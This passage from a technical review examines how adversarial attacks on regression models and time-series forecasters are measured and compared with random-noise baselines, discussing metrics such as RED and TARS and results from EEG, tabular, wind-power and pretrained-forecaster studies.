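Published results show the same effect. Liu and colleagues attacked a forecaster built on the language model GPT-4, and their figures for Istanbul traffic data give a ratio of 7.8 in MSE and 5.1 in MAE. They say the noise had "the same perturbation intensity" as the attack, which could mean an equal standard deviation or an equal largest change, so the relative size of the noise and the attack is somewhat uncertain in both ratios.

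The choice of error measure can change which attack looks stronger. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, FGSM raises the average MSE on electricity transformer data by 4.28%, compared with 4.04% for an attack called ATSG. But ATSG raises the MAE more, by 3.23% compared with 3.09% for FGSM.

The ratio is not useful when noise does little or no harm. If the noise in the example had lowered the third hour by 10 MW instead of raising it, the noisy MAE would have been 20, the same as the clean MAE, and the ratio would have been infinite. In some of the tests by Liu and colleagues, noise made the forecasts slightly more accurate, which makes the ratio negative. In these cases the three underlying errors are more informative than any ratio, but a ratio based on displacement is still usable.

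### Relative error and small denominators

To compare models, researchers usually divide the added error by the clean error. Zhang and colleagues call their version *Relative Error Deviation* (RED). With $E$ for any error measure and κ for a small constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\text{RED}=\frac{E^{\text{adv}}-E^{\text{clean}}}{E^{\text{clean}}+\kappa}\ \text{(untargeted)},\qquad \text{RED}=\frac{E^{\text{clean}}-E^{\text{adv}}}{E^{\text{clean}}+\kappa}\ \text{(targeted)}$$

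In the targeted version, both errors are distances from the attacker's target. A higher RED always means a more successful attack, but the two versions have different ranges. An untargeted RED has no upper limit, and a value of 2 means that the error has tripled. A targeted RED has a maximum of 1, reached when the forecast matches the target, and is negative if the attack leaves the forecast further from the target than before.

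In the untargeted version, Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode passes the clean forecast to the RED formula as the reference. The clean error would then be zero, and RED would be an arbitrary and enormous number, the displacement divided by κ. They evidently didn't compute their results this way, because one of their scores is negative, which can happen only if the clean error was above zero.

Even with the right reference, a very small clean error inflates RED. Suppose an attack adds 0.10 to the NMAE of two models. If one has a clean NMAE of 0.02 and the other 0.50, their RED scores are 5 and 0.2. The first model is still far more accurate under attack, with an error of 0.12 against 0.60. Zhang and colleagues warn of this effect, and it could matter for their own rankings. Under a query-only attack on solar data, a forecaster called TimesFM has a RED of 3.03 and TabPFN-TS has 1.64. Multiplying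 by their clean errors, 0.36 and 0.92, gives added errors of roughly 1.1 and 1.5, which reverses the order. (This is only approximate, because each RED is an average over several budgets.)

RED divides by the clean error, so a large clean error lowers the score. Zhang and colleagues found lower RED scores for most models at longer horizons and suggest this is because those forecasts were less accurate to begin with. For the same reason, accurate models may appear less robust partly because their scores are divided by a smaller clean error.

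*TS-Fault* (2026), a benchmark of faults in the inputs to forecasting models, divides the squared error with the fault by the clean squared error and treats a ratio of 10 or more as a catastrophic failure. It notes that a model with a tiny clean error can reach a large ratio after a modest absolute rise in error. Squaring the errors makes large ratios easier to reach, since a tenfold rise in MSE is only about a 3.2-fold rise in RMSE.

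Averaging makes the inflation worse. Suppose an attack adds 10 to the errors of three windows with clean errors of 1, 50 and 100. The relative increases are 10, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Summary of the three windows | Relative increase |
|---|---|
| Mean of the three ratios | 3.43 |
| Median of the three ratios | 0.20 |
| Total added error ÷ total clean error | 0.20 |

TS-Fault uses medians because a few extreme cases dominate its means. Another solution is to divide by a quantity that doesn't depend on the model, such as the standard deviation of the series or the error of a forecast that repeats the last value.

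### Curves, thresholds and smallest perturbations

Zhang and colleagues supplement RED with *robustness curves*, which plot absolute error against the budget. Their main tables average RED over 16 combinations of ε and the share of altered readings. If damage rises with the budget, the largest budgets dominate that average, but a curve also shows the error at small budgets.

Plotting noise and the attack on the same axes shows the gap between their curves in two ways. For the earlier linear model with 100 inputs, the attack adds 500 times as much squared error as noise of the same size (the vertical gap), and noise would have to be about 22 times larger than the attack to do as much damage (the horizontal gap).

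A study can report the mean or median size of the smallest successful perturbation instead of the worst-case loss within a budget. Carlini and colleagues list this as another common measure of robustness. In regression, a perturbation succeeds if it moves the forecast by a required amount $t$, as in the CW-R attack. The median is safer than the mean because the search may find no sufficient perturbation for some windows. For noise, the smallest sufficient size depends on how often it must succeed, so the experimenter must also state that rate. To shift the averaging model's forecast by 20 MW, an attacker needs to change each reading by 20 MW. Gaussian noise shifts the forecast by at least that much in half of all draws when its standard deviation is about 290 MW, and in 1% of draws when it is 76 MW. The noise's standard deviation is therefore 14.5 or 3.8 times the attacker's change, depending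 on the required success rate.

A threshold success rate fixes the budget instead and counts how often the shift reaches $t$. With changes of up to 40 MW, the attack on the averaging model always reaches 40 MW. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40 MW gives these results:

| Required shift | Attack succeeds | Noise succeeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MW | 100% | 62% | 1.6 |
| 10 MW | 100% | 1.4% | 70 |
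| 20 MW | 100% | about 0.0001% | about a million |
| 50 MW | 0% | 0% | undefined |

A success rate is useful when the threshold for success has a practical meaning, such as the load at which an operator starts another generator. If the researcher chose the threshold for convenience, readers can learn little about the model from the rate.

### Scoring a targeted attack

An attacker who wants a forecast of rising wind power may miss the target and still ruin the forecast. Heinrich and colleagues therefore combine two scores, each between 0 (very vulnerable) and 1 (robust). The *performance robustness score* (PRS) depends on the error against the truth, $y$. The *deformation robustness score* (DRS) depends on the distance to the attacker's target, $y^{\text{tar}}$:

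$$\text{PRS}=\min\!\left(\exp\!\Big(1-\frac{\text{RMSE}(\hat y^{\text{adv}},y)}{\text{RMSE}(\hat y,y)+\gamma}\Big),\,1\right)$$

$$\text{DRS}=\min\!\left(\exp\!\Big(1-\frac{\text{RMSE}(\hat y,y^{\text{tar}})}{\text{RMSE}(\hat y^{\text{adv}},y^{\text{tar}})+\gamma}\Big),\,1\right)$$

The constant γ is tiny and prevents division by zero. If the attack doubles the error, PRS is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. If it halves the distance to the target, DRS is also 0.37. The *total adversarial robustness score* (TARS) combines the two:

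$$\text{TARS}_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{PRS}\cdot\text{DRS}}{\beta^2\,\text{PRS}+\text{DRS}}$$

With β = 1, TARS is the harmonic mean of PRS and DRS, which is low whenever either score is low. A larger β gives DRS more weight. Suppose an attack raises the error from 20 to 40 but reduces the distance to the target only from 100 to 80. PRS is then 0.37, DRS is 0.78 and TARS, with β = 1, is 0.50. Heinrich and colleagues recommend computing TARS separately for each target, since a model may resist some targets better than others.

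Some attackers only want the forecast to fall within a band. For these attacks, DRS uses a version of the RMSE that counts only the distance outside the band. If the clean forecast is already inside the band, the attacker already has what they want, yet the formula gives the maximum DRS of 1 wherever the attack moves the forecast.

PRS has the same small denominator as RED, so an error that rises from 0.1 to 1 gives a PRS of about 0.0001, even if an error of 1 would be acceptable. The exponential also compresses the scores for severe damage into a narrow range, so errors that grow sixfold and ninefold both score below 0.01.

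Capping the PRS at 1 biases it toward showing harm from noise, because improvements in some forecasts cannot offset losses in others. Suppose noise raises the error of one forecast from 10 to 12 and lowers that of another from 10 to 8. The average error stays at 10, but the PRS values are 0.82 and 1, which average 0.91. The cap explains an odd result in the wind study, where noise slightly reduced one model's average RMSE, from 5.24% to 5.22% of capacity, yet its PRS was 0.93.

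### What a study should report

A reader can recalculate most of these measures if a study reports the following:

- the budget as a number with its norm and unit, plus the mean and standard deviation of each series, so that others can convert it
- the number and position of the altered readings, for the attack and for the noise
- the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes of both perturbations as the model received them, after any clipping
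- the distribution of the noise, any correlation between its errors, the number of draws, and both the average and the worst result
- the attack's reference, starting point, number of steps and number of model runs, with evidence that it beats noise, a single gradient step and a query-only search
- the clean, noisy and attacked errors in the original units, in both MAE and RMSE, on the same forecasts
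- the displacement from the clean forecast under noise and under attack
- results for several budgets, including one small enough that halving it halves the displacement under attack
- the method of averaging over windows and series, and the number of cases in which noise reduced the error

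## Results on regression models

Studies of regression models usually report how much an attack raises the error, but few include a random-noise baseline, which would show how much the direction of the perturbation matters. Most of these studies date from 2018 to 2020 and used small networks.

### Experiments with a baseline

*White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* has the clearest comparison. The researchers used EEG recordings of brain activity to predict the drowsiness of 15 people in a driving experiment and the reaction times of 17 people in an attention test. They trained a linear model and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Two attacks, CW-R and IFGSM-R, had to raise each prediction by at least 0.2. The researchers scaled Gaussian noise to roughly the ℓ2 length of the longest attack perturbation. For the neural network, trained and tested on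 the same person, the average results were:

| Change to the input | Drowsiness: ℓ2 length | Drowsiness: RMSE | Reaction time: ℓ2 length | Reaction time: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1355 | 0 | 0.1445 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.87 | 0.1355 | 8.07 | 0.1445 |
| CW-R | 0.59 | 0.2368 | 3.70 | 0.2693 |
| IFGSM-R | 1.73 | 0.2788 | 7.84 | 0.2828 |

Noise left the RMSE unchanged to four decimal places in all eight combinations of dataset, model and training method. It also left the mean prediction unchanged, but that is weaker evidence because upward and downward shifts cancel in a mean.

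The study doesn't state how many values the attacker could change, but its results imply a minimum. IFGSM-R changed no value by more than 0.03, so a perturbation with a length of 7.84 must have altered at least (7.84/0.03)², or about 68,000, values. The √d prediction is then a ratio of at least 261. CW-R needed a length of 3.70 to raise the reaction-time prediction by 0.2, so a change in the same direction that was as long as the noise could raise it by about 0.44. In a random direction, the typical shift would be at most 0.44/261, or 0.0017, which would raise the RMSE by only 0.00001. The measured result agrees with this but can't confirm the exact ratio, because an increase in the RMSE would be visible at four decimal places only if the ratio were below about 80.

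Part of this gap comes from the different frequencies of the attacks and the noise. Both models use the signal's strength between 4 and 13 Hz, and the attacks on the reaction-time network have most of their energy between 3 and 10 Hz. Gaussian noise in a signal sampled 256 times per second is spread evenly from 0 to 128 Hz, so only about 5% of its energy falls between 3 and 10 Hz. Noise with the same total energy confined to that range could disturb the predictions about four times as much.

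Balda and colleagues also matched their noise to their attacks. The noise had the same ℓ2 length as the attack, changed every value by the full ℓ∞ limit with random signs, or changed the same number of randomly chosen pixels. Besides the colouring network, they tested two *autoencoders*, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. In one example, an autoencoder for handwritten digits removed the random noise but failed to reconstruct the digit when the image was attacked. Another autoencoder, for small colour photographs, withstood changes to a single pixel, but an attack on 100 of its 1,024 pixels did much more damage than noise on 100 random pixels. The researchers plotted averages over only 20 images and did not print the values, so a precise ratio is not available.

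The theory may explain why noise affected the first autoencoder so little. It compresses the 784 pixels of a digit by 96%, to about 31 values. The output depends only on these values, so the stable rank of the Jacobian is at most about 31. Under an ℓ2 budget, a small attack therefore moves the output between 5 and 28 times as far as noise does. The second autoencoder compresses its 3,072 input values only by half, so its minimum ratio is 1.4.

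*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* trained an image generator to add fog to clear road photographs, then trained another version to add fog that would also move a steering model's predicted angle by at least 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). The paper set no limit on the norm and did not test random noise, but the original generator's fog can serve as a baseline because, like random noise, it is produced without reference to the steering model. The two kinds of fog also changed the photographs by about the same amount, a root-mean-square of 55 or 56 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255.

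Predictions under directed and ordinary fog differed by an average of 1.09 radians for the AutoPilot steering model and 0.76 for one from Comma AI. The study reports an average deviation of 1.81 radians for AutoPilot under directed fog, but gives no such figure for ordinary fog. If both averages cover the same images and the deviation is from the clean prediction, ordinary fog must have moved the angle by at least 1.81 − 1.09 = 0.72 radians on average. Even ordinary fog would then be a serious problem for this model, unlike random noise in the EEG experiment. With a second type of generator, the difference for AutoPilot rose to 1.31 radians, but the directed fog also changed the images more than the ordinary fog did.

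### Tables without a noise test

Nguyen and Raff attacked networks trained on five tabular datasets, one of which has two targets. Each network had one hidden layer as wide as its input. The attacks could change each normalised feature by up to 0.1, and the results are averages over six retrained networks. They did not test noise, so the last column below gives a calculated minimum for random noise of +0.1 or −0.1 on each feature.

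| Target | Inputs | Clean MSE | FGSM | PGD | PGD ÷ clean | Minimum MSE with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 13 | 14.7 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 3.3 | 15.5 |
| Ship's compressor wear | 16 | 0.00034 | 0.0172 | 0.0173 | 51 | 0.0011 |
| Ship's turbine wear | 16 | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.0132 | 95 | 0.0008 |
| Murders in a community | 101 | 1,840 | 2,010 | 2,010 | 1.1 | 1,840 |
| Position of a CT image in the body | 384 | 94.1 | 516 | 522 | 5.5 | 94.6 |
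| Malware risk score | 482 | 0.067 | 0.278 | 0.322 | 4.8 | 0.067 |

The calculation assumes that each network is nearly linear within the budget. For the ship's compressor, the RMSE rises from 0.018 to 0.132 under PGD, so the attack must shift the predictions by a root-mean-square of at least 0.113. With 16 inputs, random signs produce at least a quarter of that shift, or 0.028, which more than triples the clean MSE. The true error under random signs could lie anywhere between this minimum and the error under attack. For the CT images, the minimum increase is only 0.5%, which could easily go undetected in a noise test.

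The near tie between FGSM and PGD supports the assumption of linearity. A single FGSM step is already optimal against linear regression, as Haldar and Song confirm in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (2023), and on five of the six targets PGD added little more than 1%. The exception is the malware network, whose output passes through a curve that keeps it between 0 and 1. (As printed, Nguyen and Raff's PGD formula always uses the gradient at the clean input, which would make PGD identical to FGSM. The malware results suggest that they did recompute it.)

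The number of inputs doesn't predict the relative damage. The largest increases occurred with 16 inputs and the smallest with 101. The murder predictions look robust mainly because they were poor to begin with. Their clean RMSE was about 43 murders, so an attack that shifted the predictions by a few murders barely raised it.

Most later work on tabular data concerns classifiers. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, counts 61 attacks, 58 of them against classifiers. It suggests that regression has fewer suitable datasets and faces fewer threats in practice. *TabAttackBench* (2025) compares five attacks on 11 tabular datasets and includes Gaussian noise as a baseline, which Nguyen and Raff did not.

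Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025), in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, predicted *path loss*, the weakening of a signal between a 5G base station and a user. Their simulation of central Boston produced 105,842 records with up to 11 usable inputs, including distance, arrival angle and received power. FGSM raised the MSE of a linear regression by 33%, from 38.51 to 51.40. They also trained a separate classifier to detect altered records, and removing the records it flagged brought the MSE back down to 37.55.

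Legashev and colleagues did not test random noise, and their perturbation budget is unclear. They print ε as $1^{-10}$, which equals 1, and do not say how they scaled the inputs. If they meant $10^{-10}$ and left the inputs unscaled, the attack probably worked through received power in watts or arrival time in seconds, where so small a change could matter. One input would then account for almost the whole shift in the prediction, and random signs would move the prediction nearly as far as FGSM, though often in a harmless direction. Even if all 11 inputs mattered equally, the worst shift would be only 3.3 times the typical shift from random signs.

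### Training for stability

Nguyen and Raff attribute adversarial vulnerability to *numerical instability*, meaning that two nearly identical inputs can produce very different outputs. To discourage this, they add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\big(y-f(x)\big)^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\Big[\big(f(x)-f(x+\Delta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here Δ is a random change within a set distance, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. Training penalizes the network if random changes move its output, even though the aim is to resist adversarial ones. For a nearly linear network, the penalty is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so reducing the penalty also limits the effect of an attack.

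The final version does not penalize output changes that a regression model should make. It finds each training example's nearest neighbour and ignores any output change smaller than the difference between their true values. If the most similar house sold for $2,000 more, it penalizes only changes above $2,000. The distance to the neighbour also sets the size of the random changes, so they are smaller where examples are close together. Nguyen and Raff call the method *adversarial numerical stability regularization* (ANSR) and estimate the average from 100 random draws.

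Under PGD, ANSR reduced the MSE for house prices from 48.9 to 25.0 with almost no change in clean accuracy. For the CT images, it reduced the attacked error from 522 to 321 but raised the clean error from 94 to 145. The largest improvement, from 2,010 to 287 for the murder predictions, came mostly from a better fit, since the clean error also fell from 1,840 to 252. The attack raised the defended model's error by 14%, compared with 9% for the undefended model. For the ship's turbine, the improvement from 0.0132 to 0.0127 was smaller than the variation between retrained networks.

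On the malware data, an older penalty on the gradient itself gave a lower error under PGD than ANSR did (0.157 compared with 0.251). However, FGSM raised the error of the network trained with the gradient penalty to 0.169. PGD had the same budget and should have raised the error at least as much, so it evidently missed the worst case.

Nguyen and Raff also tested whether attacks did the most damage to examples with large target values, or to those in sparse regions of the data. Neither pattern held consistently, and in the ship data the most successful attacks were on examples with close neighbours. They conclude that numerical instability is the best current explanation. This fairly describes what goes wrong but comes close to restating the problem, since an unstable function is by definition one whose output can change a lot when its input changes slightly. It doesn't explain why training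 produces such a function for one dataset and not another.

Yu and colleagues took a different approach, the *information bottleneck*. It trains a network to keep the information it needs for a prediction and discard as much of the rest of the input as possible. Their version, CS-IB, measures both with the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It also encourages similar inputs to have similar predictions, which they connect to Nguyen and Raff's idea of stability. They tested four tables and two image tasks:

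| Task | Clean RMSE | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Household energy use | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Beijing air pollution | 0.02–0.03 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.40–0.41 | 1.48 | 1.79 |
| Rotation of a handwritten digit | 3.9–4.2 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Age from a photograph (years) | 8.7 | 10.8 | 12.1 |

The clean column covers two levels of compression because Yu and colleagues don't specify which one applies to the attack results. CS-IB had the lowest error in 11 of 12 comparisons with five other bottleneck methods. The exception was PGD on house prices, where a rival had the lowest error, 0.73. Yu and colleagues nevertheless write that CS-IB outperformed the others under both attacks. Their main attack results don't include random noise. They also don't include a network trained without a bottleneck, so they can't show how much protection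 the bottleneck itself provides.

The two attack columns can't be compared directly, because the attacks had different budgets. FGSM could change each value by 0.1 in the tabular data and 1/255 in the images, while the stated budget for PGD is 0.3 throughout. If that budget applied to the images on the same scale, PGD could change each pixel about 77 times as much as FGSM. Yet it added only 1.2 years to the error, so either the units differed or the PGD search was weak.

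Training on the steering study's own foggy images cut AutoPilot's average deviation under directed fog from 1.81 to 0.17 radians, and the Comma AI model's from 1.88 to 0.20. The test images came from the same fog generator as the training images, so the result may not extend to other kinds of fog.

### Few inputs and many inputs

For a table with 13 inputs, the worst shift is at most 3.6 times the typical shift from random signs. With 482 inputs the limit is 22 times, and for the EEG recordings it is at least 261 times. A noise test on a small table can therefore reveal some of the sensitivity that an attack would exploit, but the same test on the EEG recordings found nothing.

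The EEG models also average away much of the noise before making a prediction. They reduce tens of thousands of readings to the average strength of two frequency bands in each of at most 64 channels. Independent errors largely cancel in such averages, but an attacker's changes do not. Image networks often combine neighbouring pixels, to similar effect. In a table, a single column may hold information found in no other column, so nothing cancels an error there.

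However, redundant columns can make a small model extremely sensitive. Suppose two sensors always agree, and a model predicts 10 times the first reading minus 9 times the second. When both read 5, it predicts 5, just as a model that averages them would. If the first reading rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.1, the prediction rises by 1.9. If each reading instead rises or falls by 0.1 at random, the root-mean-square shift is 1.3, so noise is nearly as harmful as an attack. The averaging model's prediction never shifts by more than 0.1 in either case. The 16 inputs in the ship data all come from a simulation of one propulsion system, so redundancy might explain why those networks were so fragile. Nguyen and Raff did not test this.

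The damage from an ℓ∞ attack also depends on the budget, which is usually much smaller for images. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, FGSM raised the error in predicting age from images by about 25% and the error in predicting house prices by about 150%. This difference doesn't mean the image network is more robust, because the attack could change each pixel by only 1/255 but each feature of a house by 0.1.

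Even the number of inputs in a table can be ambiguous. The Adult dataset in *TabAttackBench* has 14 features, but 8 are categorical, and the benchmark converts these into 99 columns of zeros and ones. The theoretical limit on the ratio is about 10 for the resulting 105 columns and 2.4 for the 6 numerical features alone. The larger limit applies only if an attacker can change a category by a fraction, which has no meaning in a real record.

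## Gradient attacks on time-series forecasters

A forecaster runs every hour or every day, and each run reads mostly the same values as the one before, whereas a house-price model reads each record once. Many forecasters also take their own predictions as inputs, and some return random samples instead of a single number. An attacker has to deal with these properties, which also affect how the damage from an attack compares with the damage from random noise.

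### Predictions as inputs

A step-by-step forecaster predicts the next value, treats that prediction as a new reading and predicts again, so an error in the first prediction carries over into later ones. Suppose a model predicts each hour's deviation from the average load as $\varphi$ times the previous hour's deviation. Its forecast deviation $h$ hours ahead is $\varphi^h$ times the latest one. If an attacker adds 40 MW to the latest reading, the forecast for 24 hours ahead rises by 3 MW when $\varphi$ is 0.9, by 40 MW when $\varphi$ is 1 and by 129 MW when $\varphi$ is 1.05.

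Feeding errors forward doesn't by itself make an attack shift forecasts further than random noise does. In this example, every forecast depends on a single reading. Noise of ±40 MW therefore shifts the forecasts exactly as far as an attack with the same ℓ∞ budget, whatever the value of φ, and the attacker's only advantage is choosing the direction.

### Gradients through random samples

A probabilistic step-by-step forecaster predicts a distribution for the next value, draws a value from it and feeds that value back in. Repeating this produces one possible future, called a sample path, and the forecast summarises many sample paths. A gradient attack needs the derivative of the forecast with respect to the input, but the random draws interrupt the calculation.

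One solution is to make all the random choices in advance. If the predicted distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, a draw from it can be written as

$$z=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,\eta$$

where η comes from a standard bell curve. With η fixed, $z$ is an ordinary function of $x$. Suppose $\mu(x)=0.8x$ and $\sigma(x)=0.1x$. The derivative of $z$ is then $0.8+0.1\eta$, which is 0.95 for η = 1.5 and 0.65 for η = −1.5. The attacker averages these derivatives over many paths and uses the result in FGSM or PGD.

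Fixing the draws also makes small effects measurable. If a forecast averages 100 paths with a standard deviation of 100 MW, two separate runs on the same input typically differ by about 14 MW, which would hide a 3 MW shift caused by a perturbation. Using the same draws for the clean and perturbed inputs removes most of this variation, in noise tests as well as in attacks.

The method fails if the attacker wants to change a probability, such as the forecast chance that a price will exceed a level $c$. Each path is either above $c$ or below it, and a tiny input change moves none of them across, so the gradient is zero. A different formula, the *score-function estimator*, avoids the problem:

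$$\nabla_x P(z>c)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{z>c\}\,\nabla_x\log p(z\mid x)\big]$$

It differentiates the probability of each draw instead of the draw itself. Suppose the price has a standard deviation of 1 and $c$ is 1 above the mean, so the price has a 16% chance of exceeding $c$. The formula gives a derivative of 0.24 with respect to the mean, so raising the mean by 0.1 adds about 2.4 percentage points to that chance. The estimate usually varies more from run to run than the first method's, so it needs more samples.

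Dang-Nhu and colleagues published an attack in 2020 on probabilistic forecasters that predict one step at a time. Zhang and colleagues group it with other early attacks that target particular forecasting architectures.

### One value for each timestamp

Successive windows overlap, so an attacker who falsifies a stored reading changes it in every window that contains it. This can limit an attack, as in the two-day forecaster of Alfeld and colleagues, which multiplies the previous day's value by 0.5 and the value from the day before that by −0.6. Raising Tuesday's value raises Wednesday's forecast but lowers Thursday's, so the attacker cannot raise both forecasts by changing that value alone.

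If the attacker could choose new false values for each window, with changes of up to 0.1, every next-day forecast could rise by 0.11. With only one false value per day, the average rise over a long period cannot exceed 0.01, because a change that raises one forecast lowers another, mostly cancelling the gain. An attacker who doesn't care about direction can still shift every forecast by 0.11, alternately up and down, by adding 0.1 one day and subtracting it the next.

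*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* measures this effect for neural networks. Its attack, MI-TGAM, computes the gradient for every window, adds up each timestamp's gradients across all the windows that contain it, and takes a momentum step along the signs of the totals. It repeats this ten times. Each reading can change by up to 10% of its size. Windows and horizons are both 96 steps long.

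The researchers compared MI-TGAM with attacks that treat each window separately. To make those attacks consistent, they picked one of the conflicting values for each timestamp at random. The increases in squared error for TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, on road-traffic data were:

| Attack | Separate values for each window | One value per timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
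| ATSG (FGSM on the absolute error) | 103.7% | 3.2% |
| ADJM (pushes each forecast up or down) | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| MI-TGAM | – | 15.5% |

Requiring consistency therefore weakens the attack considerably, with the best consistent attack doing less than a fifth of the damage of FGSM with separate values. This comparison covers only one model and one dataset, and a better consistent attack might exist. The other attacks lost nearly all their effect, partly because random selection mixes signs meant for different windows. Averaging the conflicting values, or taking the majority sign, would have been a fairer conversion.

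MI-TGAM also needs information that a live attacker lacks. To choose the false value for one hour, it uses every window containing that hour and the true values that each window should predict. The last of these windows starts at that hour, and its forecast ends 191 hours later, so a live attacker would have to predict almost eight days of data before falsifying the first reading. MI-TGAM is therefore a good way to measure what consistent tampering could do to archived data, but its results probably overstate the danger to a running system.

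The study has no random-noise baseline, but some of its results come close to one. The researchers tested three other forecasters on the separate-value perturbations that FGSM had computed for TimesNet. These perturbations raised TimesNet's squared error by 85.9%, but they raised FreTS's by only 1.5% and iTransformer's by 2.0%, and lowered SegRNN's by 3.0%. They had the same size in every norm for all four models, so size alone cannot explain the increase in TimesNet's error. Differences in the models' general sensitivity could explain part of the gap.

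Another comparison comes from Bayesian optimisation, a search that tries perturbations without using gradients. It had almost the same effect on a given forecaster whichever of the four models it had searched against, so its perturbations evidently contained little information about any of them. With one value per timestamp, the average changes in squared error across the four models were:

| Data | Bayesian optimisation | MI-TGAM |
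|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer | +0.9% | +10.9% |
| Electricity consumption | 0.0% | +25.7% |
| Road traffic | −1.0% | +9.5% |

The search may not have used the whole budget, so these figures can't replace a noise test of matched size.

### Why one step can beat many

PGD normally does at least as much damage as FGSM, as Feng and colleagues found on transformer data. But in the experiments with TimesNet and the three other forecasters, FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 12 white-box comparisons under the one-value rule, and again with separate values.

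The likely cause is the step size. PGD started from a random point between −ε and ε and took ten steps of ε/10, so no reading could move further than ε from its starting point. If every step raises a reading, a start at −0.6ε ends at 0.4ε, while any start above zero reaches the limit of ε. The average final perturbation over all starts is 0.75ε. FGSM starts from the clean input and moves each reading by the full ε.

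The separate-value results provide a check on this explanation. If the network is nearly linear and its clean error is always the same size, an 85.9% rise in squared error means FGSM shifted the forecast by about 36% of the clean error. Three quarters of that shift would raise the squared error by 62%, close to the 59.6% that PGD achieved. BIM, which takes the same ten steps but starts from the clean input, matched FGSM to two decimal places, as expected if the gradient's signs hardly changed.

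Doubling the step size would have let PGD cross the whole range from any starting point. Heinrich and colleagues used steps of 2ε/100 in a 100-step attack, started from the clean input, and found that doubling the number of steps made no difference. When FGSM beats PGD, PGD probably has poor settings, and neither result is a good estimate of the worst case.

FGSM also did not find the worst-case perturbation for TimesNet. ATSG and ADJM raised the squared error more, although only FGSM followed the gradient of the squared error. That gradient gives the most weight to forecast steps that are already badly wrong. The perturbation signs that most increase the error at those steps may leave the error at other steps unchanged or even reduce it.

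### Wind power with a noise test

Heinrich and colleagues are among the few who tested random noise with the same ε as their attack. They studied two kinds of model that forecast wind power over the next 8 hours. For each of ten Australian wind farms, a recurrent network (LSTM) read the last 12 hours of power output and the predicted wind speeds for the next 8 hours. For Germany as a whole, a convolutional network (CNN) read maps of predicted wind speed. The attacker could change only the predicted wind speeds, by up to 0.15 standard deviations.

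The table gives the RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity, averaged over ten test sets for the LSTM and eight for the CNN. The noise column shows the most damaging of 100 random draws.

| Model | Training | Clean | Noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| LSTM | Adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |
| CNN | Ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| CNN | Adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |

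Noise did almost no harm to either ordinary model, but the attack made the CNN useless and the LSTM only somewhat worse. Testing with noise alone would not have revealed this difference, and would have made the CNN look slightly safer than the LSTM.

For the LSTM, the attack raised the RMSE by 2.40 points and noise raised it by 0.11, a ratio of 22. The distances they moved the forecasts were much more similar. The attack must have moved them by at least 2.40 points, while noise, which raised the mean squared error from roughly 166 to 169, moved them by up to 1.7 points. With only eight wind speeds to change, the attack could not have moved a nearly linear forecast more than 2.8 times as far as random signs of the same size, or about 5 times as far as Gaussian noise shrunk to fit the budget. Most of the 22-fold gap therefore arises because the attack always pushes forecasts away from the truth,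 whereas random shifts go in both directions and their effects on the error largely cancel.

The CNN takes 42,500 wind speeds as input for each forecast hour, so the attack could move its forecast up to 206 times as far as random signs would. If the attack moved the forecast by 41 points, random signs might move it by only 0.2 points, which would raise an RMSE of 5.24 by less than 0.01. The noise result fits this estimate well.

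Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the large number of inputs made the CNN vulnerable. Having many inputs explains why noise had so little effect, but it doesn't guarantee that an attack will be effective. The two models also differed in other ways. The LSTM could rely on recent power measurements, which the attacker was not allowed to change, while the CNN had only the falsified maps. Giving the CNN recent measurements, or letting the attacker change the LSTM's, would show how much this difference mattered.

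Some of the LSTM's error may be a correct response to the altered wind speeds, since a model should predict more power from more wind. To force a chosen forecast on it, the researchers needed changes of up to 3 standard deviations, about 10 metres per second, and the falsified wind speeds often had the same shape as the resulting power forecast. This does not explain the CNN's shift of at least 41 points, which is far larger than the 10% of capacity that the permitted changes in wind speed could justify.

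Training on attacked examples cut the CNN's accuracy loss under attack from 41 points to 1.6 and lowered its clean accuracy by about one point. It made little difference for the LSTM. Both training and testing used untargeted PGD with the same budget, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would handle larger or different perturbations.

### Six pretrained forecasters

Zhang and colleagues attacked six pretrained forecasters on eight datasets. The table shows the average relative increase in error (RED) for the four they could attack with PGD. A value of 1 means the error doubled. The last column gives a rough estimate of TimesFM's error under attack, calculated by applying this increase to its clean error and expressed as a multiple of the average true value.

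| Data | TimesFM | Moirai | UniTS | TimeMoE | TimesFM clean error | TimesFM attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle road traffic | 27.5 | 1.61 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 2.0 |
| Web operations | 14.6 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 14 |
| Electricity | 27.3 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 7.6 |
| Electricity transformer | 32.5 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 7.7 |
| Sales | 45.3 | 1.16 | 1.46 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 37 |
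| Jena weather | 38.3 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Solar power | 48.8 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 18 |
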